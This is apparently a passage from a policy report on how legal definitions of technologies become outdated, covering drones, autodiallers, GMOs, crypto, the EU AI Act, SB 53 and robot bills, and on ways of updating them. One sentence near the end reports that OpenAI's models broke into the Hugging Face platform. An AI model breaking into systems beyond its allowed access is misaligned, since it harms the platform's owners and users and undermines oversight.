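| Small-drone rule: a pilot watches | 2016 | Drones that navigate and detect other aircraft | Over-inclusive | Over 5 years, unfinished | FAA |
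| "Property" in sanctions law: somebody can own it | 1977 | Programs that nobody controls | Under-inclusive | No repair after 2 years | Nobody |
| Autodialler: a number generator | 1991 | Dialling from stored lists | Under-inclusive | No repair after 23 years | Nobody, because courts undid the FCC's attempt |
| US engineered organisms: plant-pest material | 1987 | Gene guns, then CRISPR | Under-inclusive | 9 years | APHIS, until a court cancelled its rule |
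| EU GMOs: artificial genetic change | 2001 | CRISPR | Over-inclusive | 8 years, and 10 before it applies | EU legislature |
| Draft AI Act: an intended high-risk use | 2021 | General chatbots | Under-inclusive | 2½ years | EU legislature, before the Act became law |
| Supercomputer exports: operations per second | 1996 | Cheap fast chips, and clusters of them | Both | Repeated increases from 1999, new unit in 2006 | Executive branch |

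Officials have replaced, or are close to replacing, every definition that mainly covered too much. Definitions that covered too little are still in place, with two exceptions. Congress dealt with hobby drones after a court struck down the registration rule, and the EU could still revise the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared because it had not yet adopted it. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) offers a likely reason. When a law leaves a technology alone, the people it harms have to press for a change, and their success depends on how numerous, concentrated and politically powerful they are. Someone who gets an unwanted automated text loses only a few seconds and is unlikely to lobby for a change, whereas a delivery company knows how much a ban on long drone flights costs it.

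### Definitions that held

| Definition and trigger | Year | What it later took in | What kept it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aircraft": it flies | 1958 | Drones | Separate FAA rules for different craft, and FAA restraint |
| "Investment contract": money invested for profit from others' efforts | 1933 | Token sales | Interpretation by courts and the SEC |
| "Money transmitter": moving value for other people | 2011 | Crypto exchanges | FinCEN guidance on who controls the funds |
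| "Device": intended medical purpose | 1976 | Single-purpose apps, including machine learning | Exemptions from Congress, and FDA restraint |
| "Artificial or prerecorded voice": no person is speaking | 1991 | Cloned voices | An FCC ruling |
| Images and signals, which the decision support exemption leaves out | 2016 | Language models that read scans | FDA examples |

"Device" is in both tables because the definition works for one kind of product but not another. The years also need careful reading, because the money transmitter entry gives the year FinCEN added the words that made crypto easy to cover, and the Supreme Court did not set the test for an investment contract until 1946.

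### Functions and techniques

Definitions based on function have lasted best. "Aircraft" and "investment contract" covered, without amendment, inventions that no one had imagined when Congress chose the words.

The last column of the table makes that record less impressive. The FAA, rather than the word "aircraft", distinguishes an airliner from a balsa glider. Crootof and Ard describe this as a transfer of power, because broad wording leaves later decisions to whoever interprets and enforces the law. This affected crypto investors when the SEC's approach changed with the presidency, though the statute stayed the same.

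A legislature can safely write a very broad definition only if an agency controls enforcement or the duties are light. The FAA can decline to pursue someone who throws a toy glider. The FCC has no such control over robocall law, because anyone who receives a call can sue for $500. Under a broad reading of "autodialler", ordinary smartphone users would have had to rely on everyone they texted not to sue, which helps explain why the Supreme Court rejected that reading.

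Defining a technology by its function also doesn't settle who has to comply. A program that swaps tokens may do what a money transmitter does, but if nobody controls the program, there is no one to register it or question its customers.

Definitions based on a narrow technique did badly. Engineers later learned to do without both the number generator and the plant pest. The EU's definition of a GMO avoided this problem by covering artificial genetic change in general, but it treats one small deletion like a transgene. The images and signals condition has lasted, though it is based on the software's inputs rather than its purpose. It is easy to check, and Congress chose it for the modest aim of keeping one familiar group of products under FDA review.

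Paul Ohm, a law professor whom Crootof and Ard cite, sees an advantage in narrow technical wording. He argues that a law covering only telephones stops mattering when people move to the internet, so it expires at about the right time and the legislature has to reconsider the issue. The cases support his claim that such laws expire, but not that legislatures then reconsider. Congress has not rewritten the autodialler definition, and the plant-pest test is back in force almost forty years after APHIS wrote it.

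### Numbers

Some numerical limits have lasted. The FAA's small-drone rule has covered only aircraft under 55 pounds since 2016, and that limit still makes sense even though drones have become far more capable, because weight is part of what makes a falling drone dangerous, whatever its software can do. The supercomputer limits needed constant revision because they were set in operations per second, which was only an indirect measure of how useful a computer was to a weapons designer and became a worse one with each new chip. The AI thresholds will probably need constant revision too.

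A drafter who wants a numerical threshold should therefore prefer one based on the harm itself or on something physically tied to it. For AI models, nobody has found a good measure of this kind that a developer can calculate before training.

### Intended purpose

Defining a product by its intended purpose worked for insulin calculators and CV screeners but failed for chatbots. This is a functional test, like the definition of "aircraft", which lasted, but it depends on the function the maker declares. The maker of a general-purpose product can declare almost nothing and still sell it for any use.

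The hobby test for model aircraft, which depended on the user's purpose, had a different weakness. The purpose was clear enough, but it was no longer evidence that the user was skilled or was flying over an empty field.

European legislators and officials have begun to rely less on the purpose a provider declares for its AI system. The 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent can apply to a system based on what it foreseeably produces. The Commission's draft guidelines would count a high-risk use as intended unless the provider consistently excludes it. Both bring the legal test closer to what the product can do, and the definition of "aircraft" lasted because it used that kind of test.

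### Assumed human roles

Assumptions about people lasted least well. Drafters assumed that a pilot watches the drone, that somebody owns the program, or that a doctor has time to check the advice, and often did not recognise that the law's coverage depended on these assumptions. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) point to American vehicle safety standards that presume a human driver. Crootof and Ard found an older example in New York's labour law, which still required a seat for the operator in public passenger lifts long after most lifts had stopped needing an operator.

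The rule on artificial voices also concerns a human role, but it has lasted well because Congress made it apply when no human is speaking. As machines took over the speaking, the rule covered more calls. Drafters of other rules assumed, without saying so, that a person would be present. When machines took over that person's role, those rules either had nothing left to apply to or prohibited things there was no reason to prohibit.

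### The case for neutral drafting, and its limits

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should regulate uses and effects without naming a particular technology. Its supporters expect neutral laws to treat competing technologies equally and to need fewer amendments. Such laws can also leave engineers free to find their own solution. Crootof and Ard give the example of Rwanda, whose drone rules set a safety standard and let companies decide how to meet it.

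Bennett Moses accepts the first benefit for existing technologies but doubts that wording can secure either benefit for future ones. Suppose a legislature requires every new car to have anti-lock brakes. That is unfair to a company whose different brakes work as well, so the legislature instead requires cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road. Another company then builds a car with poor brakes and a radar that warns of hazards much earlier. The car may be just as safe, but it fails the test. The legislature could make the rule more general again and regulate harmful collisions, but some later machine might not fit that rule either. The only wording that would cover every invention is something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", and no manufacturer could design a car from it.

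The practical advice is to draft laws as generally as possible while still telling people what to do. Sometimes that still requires a fairly specific rule. In 1927 the only known way to stop radio stations interfering with each other was to give them separate frequencies, so a more abstract rule would have achieved nothing. Where drafting falls short, Bennett Moses relies on agencies, courts and law reform bodies, and treats technological neutrality as something only a whole legal system can have, not a single statute.

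The second table supports this view, since an institution kept every definition that lasted workable. It also shows the risk of relying on institutions. In 2007, Bennett Moses relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024.

### Greenberg's objection from copyright

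American copyright law protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", which is about as neutral as wording gets. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, thinks it has worked badly. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out the four objections:

- Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old law to an invention it has not imagined.
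- Neutral wording has wide, blurred edges, and Congress leaves them blurred because it thinks such a law needs no updating.
- The result depends on a judge's perspective. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all helped people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for holding them liable.
- Extending old rights to every new business favours the firms that already hold those rights, so the neutrality is a pretence.

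The first three apply far beyond copyright. Two judges in the same New York courthouse disagreed within three weeks about whether sales of crypto tokens on exchanges were investment contracts, and Europe's broad definition of a GMO imposed costs on gene-edited plants that nobody could have estimated in 2001. The fourth applies less outside copyright, because a copyright owner can use the law to shut down a competitor and no company has a similar right to insist that drones be treated as aircraft.

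Greenberg would replace the general wording with a list of covered technologies, and an agency would decide whether a new technology was equivalent to one on the list. If it was not, its maker would usually pay a fee that the agency set and the copyright owner could not refuse. Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's diagnosis but objects that several narrow categories would create "a plethora of penumbrae" in place of one. The draft AI Act supports this objection, since a general-purpose chatbot did not fit any of its high-risk areas. Linford would keep the general wording and have courts order payment more often, instead of choosing between a ban and no liability.

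A defender of neutrality can accept much of this. *Technological neutrality* (2016), another article on copyright, argues that true neutrality means adjusting rights to each new setting, not merely extending them. On that view, the FAA was neutral when it treated a two-kilogram wing differently from an airliner, even though the word "aircraft" covered both.

### Clarity, and who decides later

Crootof and Ard treat technology-neutral and technology-specific wording as the ends of a scale. A park could ban AK-47s, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each successive rule lasts longer but is harder to apply. Crootof and Ard separate this choice from the choice between precise rules and loose standards, since a neutral rule can be precise, such as a limit of 50 decibels at night, and a specific one can be vague, such as a duty to use leaf blowers courteously.

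This is the most useful contribution to the dispute because it replaces a general preference for specific or neutral wording with two questions about a particular law: which errors would do more harm, and who will be able to correct them. In criminal law, for example, specific wording gives people fair warning before they risk prison. The Tornado Cash developer's conviction rested on a broadly worded offence, although FinCEN's guidance had suggested that the deciding factor was control of the funds. A gap in the law would have let some people who helped launderers go free, but the neutral wording left programmers unsure whether they were committing a crime.

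Casey and Lemley are more sceptical of definitions. They doubt that a right definition of "robot" exists, and note that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person carrying a smartphone might count as one. Their advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning conduct rather than things. Where the law must single out robots, they want courts to decide case by case using functional criteria. They think any fixed definition should be short-lived, and that regulators rather than legislators should write it.

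The advice to define conduct rather than a device works for the telephone cases. Florida's law applied to automated sales calls, so it never covered people texting their friends. But a law that requires approval before sale has to define the product, because the conduct has not happened yet. For example, the FDA has to review an insulin calculator before it can give a patient the wrong dose.

The evidence is mixed on whether definitions are better left to regulators than to legislatures. Export officials raised their computer limits four times between July 1999 and January 2001, which a legislature probably could not have done, but they relied on industry forecasts and never settled what the limits were for. APHIS took nine years to replace its plant-pest test and then lost in court. Congress, by contrast, restored drone registration within seven months of the ruling against it.

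### Defining a humanoid robot in 2026

American lawmakers have recently made much the same argument about robots, mostly Chinese ones. They worry that the machines could send data abroad or be taken over remotely. In November 2025 two senators introduced the *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025*, which would stop federal agencies from buying certain foreign humanoids. To count as a humanoid under the bill, a robot must use AI, be able to do tasks associated with people, understand spoken or written commands, and have a body that simulates the human form or "resembles a human silhouette".

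The *GUARD Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, instead covers robots that use "2 or 4 articulated limbs" to move. On 16 June 2026, Representative John Moolenaar offered wider wording in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would cover robots that use one or more limbs, or a combination of limbs and wheels.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the commentary *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* in July 2026. It argues that legislators use a robot's shape as a stand-in for its autonomy. Shape is a poor guide to danger because robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which have become popular, can leak data as easily as robots with legs. The commentary predicts that many bills that define robots by shape will soon be obsolete.

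On 28 July the FCC barred new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from the authorisation that most electronics need before anyone can import or sell them. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the term means a machine that moves on the ground at least partly by itself and has networked sensors and software that control its navigation or data collection.

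| Foreign-made robot with sensors and a network connection | Senate bill, 2025 | House bill, 2026 | June amendment | FCC, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged, follows spoken orders | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same robot without a language interface | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Two arms on a wheeled base | Disputable | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |
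| Six legs | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Vacuum cleaner weighing 8 pounds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The entry is "doubtful" because the amendment's grammar requires the robot to use both its limbs and its wheels "for locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground", and a mermaid moves on its wheels but uses its arms to pick things up. The wider wording may therefore still not cover the machine that was the most obvious reason for it. A manufacturer could avoid the Senate bill more easily, by removing the part that understands language, as in the second row.

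The FCC's definition covers more than its examples suggest. The agency's fact sheet describes the devices as mobile robots "such as humanoids and quadrupeds" (FCC, 2026), which most people would not associate with housework. Deseret News (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the definition covered household robots until the agency published answers to common questions. The answers confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests that the agency may have included them by accident, through a test that covers ground robots heavier than 4.4 pounds.

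Covering vacuum cleaners may not have been a mistake. If the concern is spying, it makes sense to include one that maps a home and sends data over the internet, but it makes little sense if the aim is to keep potentially dangerous humanoids out of the country.

The FCC also needed a list of exclusions, including road vehicles, medical devices and fixed factory arms. The U.S. Senate's earlier *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) has an even broader definition. It covers any mechanical device that moves on the ground at a distance from its operator, with no minimum weight, so a remote-controlled toy car would qualify. This breadth matters much less in the Senate bill, which restricts only federal agencies and people spending federal money, because few of them need Chinese toy cars. The FCC's rule reaches every household, so the agency had to be more careful about which devices its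 definition covered.

### How far ten failures can be trusted

Definitions that fail are easier to find than those that keep working, because a failure may lead to a lawsuit, a consultation and several law review articles. Canada's definition of a vessel has presumably covered new kinds of boat for years without anyone writing about it, and the same may be true of hundreds of technique-based definitions. The tables also leave out any definition that failed unnoticed.

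The age of the definitions that lasted is also misleading. The survival of "investment contract" and "aircraft" doesn't prove that legislators in 1933 and 1958 drafted well, because legislatures have had decades to repeal or replace the definitions from those years that failed. Most of the definitions that failed are newer, and some of them may look better after a few court rulings.

Legislators tend to use a numerical trigger when they can't describe the danger directly, so these triggers may have a poor record partly because their subjects are difficult. Eight technologies, nearly all under American or EU law, are too few to separate the effect of using a number from the effect of a difficult subject.

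The classification depends on what one thinks each law was for. If the laws had narrow purposes, the autodialler definition still works and the 1987 plant rule correctly excluded the mushroom. A reader who accepts both views can move these two rows from the first table to the second, which makes defining a technology by a narrow technique look like a reasonable choice.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act gives the clearest comparison, though an imperfect one. Courts had to choose between reading its autodialler definition narrowly and reading it in a way that made nearly everyone with a smartphone a lawbreaker. They never faced that choice with the voice definition, because no one carries a phone that calls friends in an artificial voice by default.

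## How definitions are kept current

The FCC applied the robocall law to cloned voices less than three months after it opened an inquiry into AI calls, but Congress has never rewritten the same law's definition of an autodialler. The difference is due partly to wording, and partly to who has the power to update a definition and what prompts them to use it. A legislature can arrange the last two in advance, however it words the law.

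| Method | Who can start it | How fast it has worked | Can it extend a law to something new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The legislature | 7 months for drone registration, 8 years for gene-edited plants in the EU | Yes |
| Delegated power | The agency that holds it | Four increases in 18 months for computer exports, no change in almost two years for the AI Act's compute threshold | Yes, within limits |
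| Scheduled review | Officials, on a fixed date | 21 months to the AI Act's first report | No, it only recommends |
| Expiry date | Nobody needs to | On the date | Only if an exemption expires |
| Enforcement discretion or waiver | The agency, or an applicant for a waiver | As soon as the agency decides | No |
| Reinterpretation by a court | Anyone with a case | 35 years for the American computer-hacking law | Yes, as far as the words allow |

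### Amendment by the legislature

A legislature can widen or narrow any definition, and it has to do so in public, but getting it to act is difficult. A small change to a definition seldom justifies its own bill, so it may have to wait for a suitable one. Two of the quickest amendments in these cases were part of bills with a broader purpose. Congress restored drone registration in a defence bill. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent was part of a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council adopted that package on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it.

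### Powers delegated to an agency

A legislature can also let an agency change part of a law. In the EU, the Commission does this through a "delegated act", which it adopts alone, although the Parliament or the Council can block it. Under Chapter XI of the AI Act, the Commission holds these powers for five years from August 2024. They then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke them at any time.

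The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a banned practice requires a new law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 training operations and "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected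 tens of models to pass the threshold within months and reported that the Commission was still uncommitted. The threshold in the official text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25.

The threshold may be hard to update partly because the Act gives the Commission reasons to move it in both directions. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as grounds for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a particular ability, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the aim is to watch the leading developers. The Commission would have to choose between these aims first, and a change in either direction would upset developers who had planned around the old threshold.

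The Commission can also designate an individual small but capable model as a systemic risk, even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This avoids the argument over the general threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review requires officials to examine a definition on a fixed date, even if no one has complained about it. California's SB 53 requires one every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments until June 2026. Its first recommendations, which only the legislature can act on, are due by 1 January 2027.

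The statute also lists factors for the department to consider. The department should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, and it should follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. These criteria are sound, but they favour numbers such as computing power and revenue over tests of what a model can do. The department also has to keep the first definition aimed at models "at the frontier", so it may not treat a dangerous small model as a reason to change that definition.

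The version of the AI Act set out in the European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission doesn't have to consider new high-risk areas until August 2028, or review the whole Act until August 2029.

The first annual report appeared in May 2026. Most of the governments that responded saw no need to change either list, largely because enforcement had not begun and they had no experience to judge by. That was reasonable, but it means that delaying a law also delays finding out whether its definitions work. One government asked about chatbots that offer emotional support without being medical devices. The European Commission replied that most of them fit none of the listed high-risk uses and promised to monitor them. Such a chatbot does not clearly fit any of the eight areas, and the annual review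 cannot add new areas.

### Expiry dates

Governments find ways to keep rules in force past an expiry date, which is meant to be harder to ignore than a report because the rule lapses if nobody acts. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the American supercomputer limits, expired in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Both times, the President kept the controls in force under the 1977 emergency-powers law, which the court later interpreted in *Van Loon*. The AI Act's delegated powers renew automatically, which prevents them from lapsing through inaction but also removes most of the pressure to reconsider them.

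An expiry date would probably be more useful on an exemption than on a main definition. Suppose the definition of a "key duplicator" in the imaginary Key Copying Act expired after ten years. Key shops would have no duties under the Act until the province passed a new law, so legislators would be tempted to renew the old wording without reading it. If only the exemption for people who make twenty or fewer keys expired, the companies that sell desktop key machines would have to ask legislators to restore it and explain who was using it. They would do so because they are organised and have money at stake. Neither the exemption for decision support software nor the one for model aircraft had an expiry date.

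### Enforcement discretion and waivers

An agency can relax a rule much faster than a legislature can amend it. The FDA used new guidance to ease its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, and the FAA uses waivers to let individual operators fly drones out of sight. But an agency cannot use this discretion to regulate something outside the definition. Only the legislature can grant a power like the one in section 520(o)(3), which lets the FDA bring exempt decision support software back under regulation.

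Another reason definitions that cover too little tend to last is that people harmed by a product outside the law have no interim remedy. When a definition covers too much, the agency can help the affected companies until the definition is permanently fixed.

Dickinson warns in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that officials can abuse discretion to protect allies or punish opponents, and that outsiders find it hard to tell whether an agency treats similar cases alike. A waiver is somewhat less open to abuse because the applicant has to make a case and the agency has to answer it.

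### Reinterpretation and *Loper Bright*

Courts can update a definition without changing its words, but they have to wait for a suitable case, which can take a long time. One example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the American law on computer hacking. It punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to certain computers, which at first were mainly government machines. In 1996 Congress extended the law to practically any computer connected to the internet, and within a few years most office workers used one. An employee who broke company policy by checking personal email had arguably committed a federal offence.

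Appeals courts disagreed for years about when someone exceeds their authorised access to a computer, until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The Court held, 6–3, that people exceed their access only if they obtain information they have no right to see, whatever they mean to do with it. According to Dickinson, the majority feared that the government's broader reading would make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

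Agencies used to be able to resolve unclear definitions sooner. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive. In *McLaughlin*, the Court later held, similarly, that the FCC's interpretations of the robocall law do not bind trial courts.

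An agency that interprets an old term broadly to cover a new technology therefore takes a greater risk than before. It has to persuade a court that its reading is the best one, and companies may wait years to learn whether it has succeeded. Readings that narrow a law carry the same risk, including the SEC's 2026 interpretation of when a crypto token leaves securities law. The law becomes somewhat more stable, because a new administration can no longer count on courts to accept a different reading of the same ambiguous words. But once a court has fixed the meaning, the agency cannot adjust it when the technology changes again.

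Congress can still expressly delegate the power to define a term to an agency. *Major Technological Questions* (Abramowicz and Duffy, 2024) points out that *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect a statute that gives an agency authority to make policy. The Court's example was a labour law that exempts people who provide "companionship services" and leaves the Secretary of Labor to define the term. If Congress had told the FCC to define an autodialler by regulation, the agency could have replaced the number-generator criterion without having to argue about a comma in the statute. It would still have had to write a workable definition within the limits of its authority. Under the separate major questions doctrine, courts do not let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance unless the statute authorises it fairly clearly.

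Some lawyers, including Abramowicz and Duffy, want courts to hesitate before applying any old law to a major new technology if doing so would seriously hinder its development. They compare a vague statutory phrase to a hook that may hold a hat but break under a heavy coat. On this view, the drafters of the Securities Act of 1933 made no decision about crypto-assets, so a court that finds one in their words is inventing it. If courts refuse to stretch the old law, people can try the technology and legislators can learn from the results before they regulate it openly.

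The argument about openness is good, but it depends on legislators acting. In three of the cases, a court declined to read a definition as covering a newer technology and left the matter to Congress. Congress acted within seven months of the drone registration ruling, but it only had to restore a rule the FAA had already written. Congress has not replaced the autodialler definition more than five years after *Duguid*, or changed the sanctions law two years after *Van Loon*.

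Leaving judges to update definitions has its own drawback, which Crootof and Ard call "analogical entrenchment". Once a court has compared a new technology to an old one, later courts tend to keep the comparison even if it stops fitting.

### How anyone would notice a lapse

Most of these methods depend on someone noticing that a definition has stopped working, which is hardest when there are no reports on the products it misses.

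A regulator could count the products that claim an exemption. If the number rose from a hundred to a hundred thousand, that would strongly suggest the exemption no longer matched the group its drafters had in mind. A few partial counts exist. APHIS's "Am I Regulated" letters record some of the organisms that fall outside its plant rule, but developers don't have to ask for one. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required providers to register a system that appears on the high-risk list even if they conclude it isn't high-risk. That register can't yet show a trend, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. It would also miss a general chatbot whose provider never thought it was on the list.

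Reports of harm from outside the regulated group can reveal a product that a legal definition misses. For its first review of the AI Act, the European Commission took 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 in an OECD database. It set aside those that were hypothetical, outside the Act's scope, or likely to come under other rules, which left about 30% for closer study. It then checked whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses covered them.

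The Commission's review concluded that the Act's existing bans did not cover programs that make fake nude images of people. The Act already banned AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, but such a program does not manipulate the person it depicts into doing anything. The new ban became law within weeks of the report, although the review probably contributed little, since legislators were already negotiating the package.

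The method's main limitation is that the database relies mostly on news stories. Journalists report fake nude images of schoolgirls, but a job applicant may never learn that a chatbot unfairly rejected them, so the case may never reach the news. The Commission also warned that the summaries were often too short to classify and that many incidents happened outside Europe.

Complaints could fill some of the gaps. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, describes three channels that the EU's AI Office now runs for complaints from the public, companies that build on other firms' models, and whistleblowers. All three are for suspected breaches of the Act, but the office could count the complaints it rejects because the Act doesn't cover their subject, which would provide a warning sign with little effort. The same article reports that Brando Benifei,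 who led the Parliament's work on the Act, criticised the EU for learning from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The most direct method would be to require an agency to test the definition against new products each year. The agency would choose the most widely used new products in its field, including some whose makers say the law does not apply to them. It would apply the definition to each product word by word, then publish the result and say whether it made sense given the law's purpose. Testing the draft AI Act against ChatGPT this way in December 2022 would have quickly revealed the gap. None of the laws in the eight cases requires such a test. The reviews in California and the EU come closest, but they let officials decide what evidence to examine.

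### The case against designing for the future

Dickinson thinks most of this effort is misplaced. He argues that new technologies frighten people into passing narrow laws that soon become outdated and are hard to repeal. General rules on fraud, negligence and property have lasted for centuries because they do not depend on the tools people use. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, for example, defamation law can already hold its maker liable for a defective design, or for continuing to publish the accusation after learning it was false. Fake countdown timers on shopping websites are simply a form of deception.

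Dickinson gives two further reasons for restraint. First, legislators cannot gather the scattered, local knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules, so they turn to the companies they mean to regulate. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which the legislature passed hurriedly to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on wording from lobbyists. Second, agencies must now go through so many procedures to make a rule that it may be out of date by the time they finish. APHIS's experience with gene-edited plants fits this description fairly well. Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants changes to be rare, modest and general.

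The computer-hacking law is the strongest evidence in Dickinson's article, but it also counts against the article's argument. Although Congress wrote the law for a narrow threat, it used broad wording that courts took decades to limit. Dickinson recommends this combination of general language and gradual interpretation by judges. That approach eventually worked, but for years prosecutors could threaten people with charges for breaking a website's terms of use.

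General law also acts mostly after somebody has been hurt, and it needs someone to sue. Dickinson discusses this problem for driverless cars, where nobody may be able to trace a crash to a particular mistake, and suggests solutions such as insurance or liability without proof of fault. These solutions are plausible for cars, which have manufacturers and owners, but less plausible for a crypto program that nobody controls.

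Delay in updating a definition can do harm that is easy to overlook. Dickinson notes that the public blames FDA officials for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited. Similarly, no official count includes the people harmed by a lapsed definition. Delay also gives those who gain from the lapse time to organise against a repair, as Galvin and Hacker found in social policy. Chander (2017) cautions in *Future-Proofing Law* that markets alone may not discipline a technology, and that the technology may turn out to be worse than its promoters claim.

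The legal scholar Ryan Calo sees a more active role for law. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* that Calo regards technology as expanding what people can do and law as setting the expectations for it. Yet Calo also accepts part of the case for restraint. In *Commuting to Mars*, a response to a detailed plan for compensating victims of driverless cars, he called the plan sensible for the way people use cars today but warned that it could stop working if that use changed.

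Supporters of restraint also disagree about which rules should apply while legislators wait. Dickinson thinks existing defamation law already covers chatbots. Abramowicz and Duffy think courts should doubt that old libel cases are authoritative for AI. Someone falsely accused by a chatbot could therefore have a good claim under Dickinson's view but a much weaker one under Abramowicz and Duffy's.

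Their arguments suit new laws better than the maintenance of old ones. Leaving an existing narrow statute alone does not return the technology to general principles. If Congress and APHIS do nothing about the 1987 plant rule, a developer who uses *Agrobacterium* will still need a permit or a successful petition, while one who uses a gene gun may need neither.
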